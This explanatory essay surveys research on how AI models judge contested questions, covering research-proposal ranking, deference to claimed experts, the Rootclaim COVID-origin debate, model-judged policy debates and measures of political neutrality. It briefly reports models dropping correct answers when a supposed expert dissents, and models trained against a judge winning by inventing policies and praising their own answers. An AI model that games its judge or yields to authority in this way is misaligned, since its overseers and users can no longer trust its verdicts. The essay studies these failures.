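To test whether a model can weigh evidence afresh, researchers need claims that someone has investigated but nobody has yet written about. The questions Full Fact asked just before publication come closest. A larger test could include rumours that turned out to be true, which fact-checkers investigate but seldom write up. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles carry a verdict of "true" or "mostly true", according to figures that Wack and Warren cite.

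## Model verdicts where there is no agreed answer

Some questions have no known answer to check a model's verdict against, such as how COVID-19 originated or which of two untried research plans would teach scientists more. Researchers can still measure how often a model agrees with experts on these questions, as long as the experts agree with one another.

### Choosing between research proposals

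*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to predict which one in each pair a researcher preferred.

Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Because the test is small, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

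Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements but the models could not. That difference may explain part of the gap. But in an earlier experiment, some panels of models became less accurate when they discussed debates about technology, so discussion might not have helped the models.

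### How the researchers came to agree

Four researchers first scored each set of proposals alone, and they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, so that persuasion within a pair could not inflate the figure.

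| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It helped only when combined with a filter that kept judgements that researchers were strongly confident in afterwards, fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points, which raised agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions.

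Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. In another 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Two well-informed people could discuss these differences for a long time without resolving them.

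The score measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. The labels are researchers' preferences, not the results of carrying out the proposals, so a model that spotted a fatal flaw the researchers had missed would lose points. The filters also removed many of the most contested pairs, those on which researchers were unsure. The models did badly on the remaining pairs, so they would be a poor substitute for these researchers even on fairly clear choices.

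Models do much better when they are scored on the results of their own research. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. A model that runs experiments can see when an idea fails and try another, but a judge of untried proposals or of the COVID-19 question gets no such feedback.

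### When an expert disagrees

A model that works with other models or with people also has to decide what to do when one of them disagrees. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with a text excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider. They either mentioned no other opinion, said that "another assistant" disagreed, or said that an assistant specialising in the subject disagreed. The dissenting assistant gave the opposite answer and no reasons.

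Reconsidering helps only if the model is selective about which answers it changes. Suppose it starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, then changes 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. It loses nine right answers and gains five, so its accuracy falls to 86%, even though it was five times as likely to change a wrong answer. If a is the initial accuracy, revision raises accuracy only when

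(share of wrong answers changed) / (share of right answers changed) > a / (1 − a)

At 90% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed nine. None of the five models was selective enough when the supposed expert disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. In a smaller follow-up with newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough, and its accuracy did not fall.

The expert label only partly explained why models abandoned correct answers. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when a specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the dissenter was anonymous, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly more accurate with the label than without it. Tang and Lin also ran a more controlled comparison, in which the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave identical two-sentence arguments. The label then made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For four newer models, the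 average increase was 2.0 points.

Every question in this experiment had a known answer, and Tang and Lin left out questions that the original experts had labelled "maybe". An expert's dissent should count for little when the answer is in the text provided, but on a contested question such as the origin of COVID-19 it is evidence, and it should usually make a model somewhat less confident. A yes-or-no answer can't show a small drop in confidence, so a test on contested claims would have to record how far the model's probability moved and compare that with how much the expert was likely to know.

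### A $100,000 debate on where COVID-19 came from

At least one debate between people on the origin of COVID-19 involved far more time and money than any experiment with models. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which analyses disputed questions by assigning a probability to each piece of evidence. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, took the bet and argued for a natural origin.

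Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* gives a detailed account of the debate. Its author was paid $1,000 to hold the two sides' stakes. The debate had three sessions, on the first cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides had an hour and a half to argue, followed by long questioning from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the second session.

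The two sides chose the judges together. One was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and the other was an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. They could have declared a draw, but both ruled for Miller, in written decisions of about 10,000 and 30,000 words.

The judges in experiments with AI debaters had far less time and expertise than this. Wilf nevertheless said the debate had not changed his mind, and by the end of it Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a laboratory origin a higher probability than before.

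### Why the losing side was not persuaded

Wilf's main complaint was about how the judges had weighed the evidence. Rootclaim uses Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds:

new odds of a laboratory origin = old odds × P(evidence if laboratory) / P(evidence if natural)

An early cluster of cases appeared at the Huanan market in Wuhan. Miller argued that a market selling wild animals was an obvious place for a natural outbreak to begin. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so an outbreak from a laboratory had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing there first. On those figures, the cluster favours a natural origin by up to 10,000 to 1.

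Wilf replied that the market was busy, crowded and likely to amplify an outbreak, so it had at least a 1% chance of hosting the first known cluster after a laboratory leak. He also thought a natural outbreak had less than a 3% chance of starting there, because nobody had identified markets as especially risky beforehand. On his figures, the cluster favours a natural origin by less than 3 to 1. Both men accepted that there was a cluster, but the judges could not look up which man's probabilities to use.

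Wilf also thought his caution had counted against him. The virus has an unusual feature, called a furin cleavage site, that helps it infect human cells. Wilf said he could have put the chance of the site evolving naturally at one in a million, but used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. In his view, the judges compared this adjusted figure with Miller's unadjusted 1 in 10,000. The judges said their calculations had only supplemented their ordinary reasoning, and one doubted that such a calculation was an appropriate method.

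Miller's skill was also an issue, since he seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for most objections. Wilf argued that Miller's wins on many small points had distracted from the overall picture. He wanted any future debate to be in writing, with more frequent feedback from the judges. Astral Codex Ten supports both ideas but doubts they would have changed the result.

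Six people who followed or took part in the debate published numerical estimates, which differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's was the most extreme and may have been partly a joke mocking Rootclaim. But even the four who had not argued for a side differed by a factor of about 50, which is enough to turn an 80% probability into 7%. Nearly all of them still considered a natural origin much more likely.

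The verdict is some evidence for a natural origin, since two qualified people reached it independently after hearing the best case each side could make. The forecasters' 74% is not fully independent of that verdict because, according to Astral Codex Ten, they listed this debate among ten sources they had found especially interesting.

The format also depends on finding judges who are competent and still undecided. Astral Codex Ten points out that this would be hopeless for a debate about whether the Earth is flat. The flat-Earth side would reject any judge who already thought the Earth was round, and nobody should trust the reasoning of a judge who was unsure.

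### Policy debates with a model as judge

A model judge costs much less than $5,000 and can hear the same debate again without remembering the first time. The economist Robin Hanson proposes using one for disputes over policy in *LLM-judged policy debates*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. His draft procedure is as follows:

1. Two debaters and a model each state a position on a policy claim in under 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
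2. Each debater writes an analysis of up to about 2,000 words, citing expert sources and results.
3. The model replies with its own analysis and an updated position.
4. The debaters and the model repeat the exchange twice more, and the model's last position is the verdict.

Hanson thinks that conventional opinion on many policies conflicts with details that specialists know, and that specialists who say so face accusations of political bias. In his account, a model has learned both the conventional opinion and the details, but it gives the conventional opinion when simply asked and takes the conflict into account only if someone points it out. Debaters have a reason to point it out, and three rounds of debate make it hard for the model to ignore them.

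A written procedure also lets anyone who distrusts the verdict test it, an advantage Hanson does not mention. They can submit the same texts to another company's model, or reverse the order of the debaters, and see whether the result changes. The Rootclaim debate could not be rerun this way with the same judges, because they would remember the first one.

One of two readers who objected in the comments thought models were so easy to manipulate that debaters would compete to find phrases that sway the judge whatever the evidence. Earlier experiments give this some support, since models trained against a judge have learned to win by inventing policies and praising their own answers. The debaters would also cite experts, and Tang and Lin found that an expert label can change a model's answer even when the argument stays the same. A judge that gave up its conventional opinion might be responding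 to the evidence or to the experts' names. Rerunning the debate without the names would help show which.

The other reader denied that people see models as less biased than experts. People on all sides already accuse models of bias, and the accusations are hard to refute because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict. The reader also suspected that models pick up bias from the internet text they learn from and from the filters companies add.

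Hanson suggests that the parties might agree in advance on a framework such as economic efficiency. That would keep the debate focused, but it would settle much of the value question before the debate began. In a dispute over a carbon tax, for instance, judging the tax by efficiency would largely leave out whether poor households should bear the cost. The verdict would be conditional ("if efficiency is what matters, the tax is a good idea"), and readers would need to see the condition.

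### Neutral answers and decisive verdicts

A model that declines to take sides in conversation may still take sides as a judge. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in several roles and defined neutrality separately for each:

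| Role | What the model did | What counted as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Said whether it agreed, disagreed or found the matter debatable | "Debatable" or an equivalent |
| Judging a pair | Compared a short argument for each side | A tie |
| Judging one at a time | Scored each argument from 0 to 10 | Identical scores |
| Judging a debate | Read three rounds between two copies of a model | A tie |

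The five models were generally most neutral when answering questions. All of them became much less neutral when comparing two arguments, and they also usually took sides after debates on political, moral and scientific questions. Results were mixed when the models scored arguments one at a time, partly because they often gave two well-written arguments the same score.

In an initial test, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the instructions offered a neutral option, so Radharapu and colleagues included one in every role. Their results therefore show how neutral the models were when neutrality was an explicit option.

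A judge can pick a winner without taking a side on the question. Judges were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one argument may have been better on those criteria. But some verdicts look like opinions. Judges tended to favour the choice that saved more lives in moral dilemmas, and they sided with constitutional precedent on whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens.

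Counting ties also doesn't show whether a judge favors one side overall, which matters for training. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of equally good essays, one for abortion rights and one against. The first judge never declares a tie and picks each side 50 times. The second declares 90 ties and picks the essay for abortion rights in the other ten. Measured by the share of ties, the first judge is 0% neutral and the second is 90% neutral. But if a win earns 1 point and a tie half a point, the first judge gives each side an average of 0.50, while the second gives 0.55 to the essays for abortion rights and 0.45 to those against. Only the second judge would steadily push a model trained on its verdicts toward one side.

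Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models debated and which one judged. How often a judge declared a tie depended little on which models had debated, and the researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. The tie rate doesn't show this, because a judge could declare ties about as often while picking different winners in the other debates. If the conclusion is right, though, it is a problem for Hanson's proposal, which needs a judge that changes its mind.

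They acknowledge that neutrality is not always the right response to disagreement. Their collection of questions with two valid answers includes whether Adam and Eve were real people, and people may disagree about whether it belongs there. A model that called every disputed matter debatable would do well on this test, but would also treat human-caused warming as an open question.

### Rating an argument without endorsing it

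Researchers can separate the quality of an argument from its conclusion by asking models to judge only the quality. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches on 76 controversial topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

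Larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters at least as well as those raters agreed with one another. But strong models gave lower scores overall than people did, especially to speeches by older software. One large Qwen model gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, close to the human ratings, but gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

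So a model can rank speeches roughly correctly and still be unsuitable for deciding which ones meet a fixed standard. The best model judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by human experts. GPT-4.1's speeches may be better, or the judges may be biased toward the way models write.

A model that agrees with people about the quality of speeches may still be politically biased, because the people may share its bias. To test for bias, a researcher would need speeches of similar quality on both sides of each topic and would have to check whether the model consistently scored one side higher. A panel of raters drawn from both sides would have to decide which speeches were of similar quality.

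### What counts as politically neutral

The same difficulty affects every measurement of a model's political slant. Anyone who reports that a model leans left or right has first decided what a model with no slant would do, and there are several reasonable definitions. Each of them can be applied to abortion:

| A neutral model... | On abortion, it would... | A slanted model could still pass by... |
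|---|---|---|
| takes no side | decline to say whether abortion is wrong | helping one side's campaigners more |
| helps both sides equally | write equally good speeches for each | favouring one side when it judges essays |
| makes equally many errors in each direction | repeat as few false claims from one side as from the other | facing easier questions about one side's falsehoods |
| matches public opinion | favour each position as often as the public does | following a majority that is itself one-sided |
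| seems fair to readers on both sides | get similar fairness ratings from each | leaving out facts that one side dislikes |

A developer can run the second test on thousands of paired requests by having a model grade the answers. This is cheap, but the grader may share the slant of the model it is grading, particularly if both come from the same company. Outsiders can instead ask readers from different political parties to grade the answers. These readers notice slights that a model might miss, but they may also mistake an unwelcome fact for bias.

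Radharapu and colleagues made a comparison like the fourth one, using moral dilemmas, questions of cause and ambiguous sentences for which they had the distribution of people's answers. The more consistently a judge took one side, the less its verdicts resembled that distribution. But matching public opinion gives different results in different countries, and it makes little sense for questions of fact. In the climate survey described earlier, 27% of Americans attributed warming mostly to natural changes. A model that matched the public would give that wrong answer 27% of the time.

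A slant score therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked and how slant was defined. A model could decline to give opinions, write excellent speeches for both sides, and still prefer one side's essays when it grades another model's work. An average of those results would hide the preference in grading, which is the result that would affect training.

### Three ways to answer one question

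If someone asks a chatbot whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the chatbot could give a verdict, give a probability with reasons, or describe the disagreement without taking a side.

The first answer might be, "No, it most likely came from animals." People often need a conclusion, and a clear one is easy to hold against the model later if it turns out to be wrong. Both judges in the Rootclaim debate picked a winner, though they could have declared a draw. Users can also challenge a stated verdict, but not a leaning that the model hides by refusing to answer. The main drawback is that a verdict reads much the same whether the model is 74% or 99% confident. On questions where 74% is the right figure, a model that always gives the more likely answer will be wrong about one time in four, with little warning to its users.

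The second might be: "About 75% for a natural origin, mainly because so many early cases were linked to the market. Records of unlinked early cases would lower that figure." The reader learns how sure to be and what would change the estimate, and researchers can eventually score such figures across many questions. However, the number looks more precise than it is. The four people who followed the Rootclaim debate without taking a side gave estimates that differed by a factor of 50, and a model's figure can change with the reasoning it happens to write. A range over several runs would be less misleading than a single number, but it would show only how much the model's answers vary and not how wrong they all might be.

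The third might read, "Most experts surveyed lean towards a natural origin. The two sides disagree mainly about how surprising it would be for a laboratory outbreak to surface first at that market, and how many early cases doctors missed." This shows readers where the dispute lies and lets them judge for themselves. In the Rootclaim debate, it would have been more informative than the verdict, because the gap between 10,000 to 1 and 3 to 1 explains much of why Wilf and Miller could not agree. But the model still has to choose which positions to include and how much space to give each. If it presents the two sides as equals, it misrepresents expert opinion, and a reader who has to make a decision gets little help.

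The second answer is the most useful for this question if it also names the main point of disagreement, as the third does. A verdict alone omits information that the model has, and a description without an estimate leaves most readers to guess at something they are less equipped to judge than the model is.

Abortion is a different kind of question, because a probability that it is wrong makes sense only to people who think moral questions have true answers, and even they may disagree about what evidence would change that probability. A model that gave a verdict would repeat one set of values to everyone who asked. Describing the disagreement suits this question best, and a developer can have its model do that even if it doesn't want the model to share opinions.
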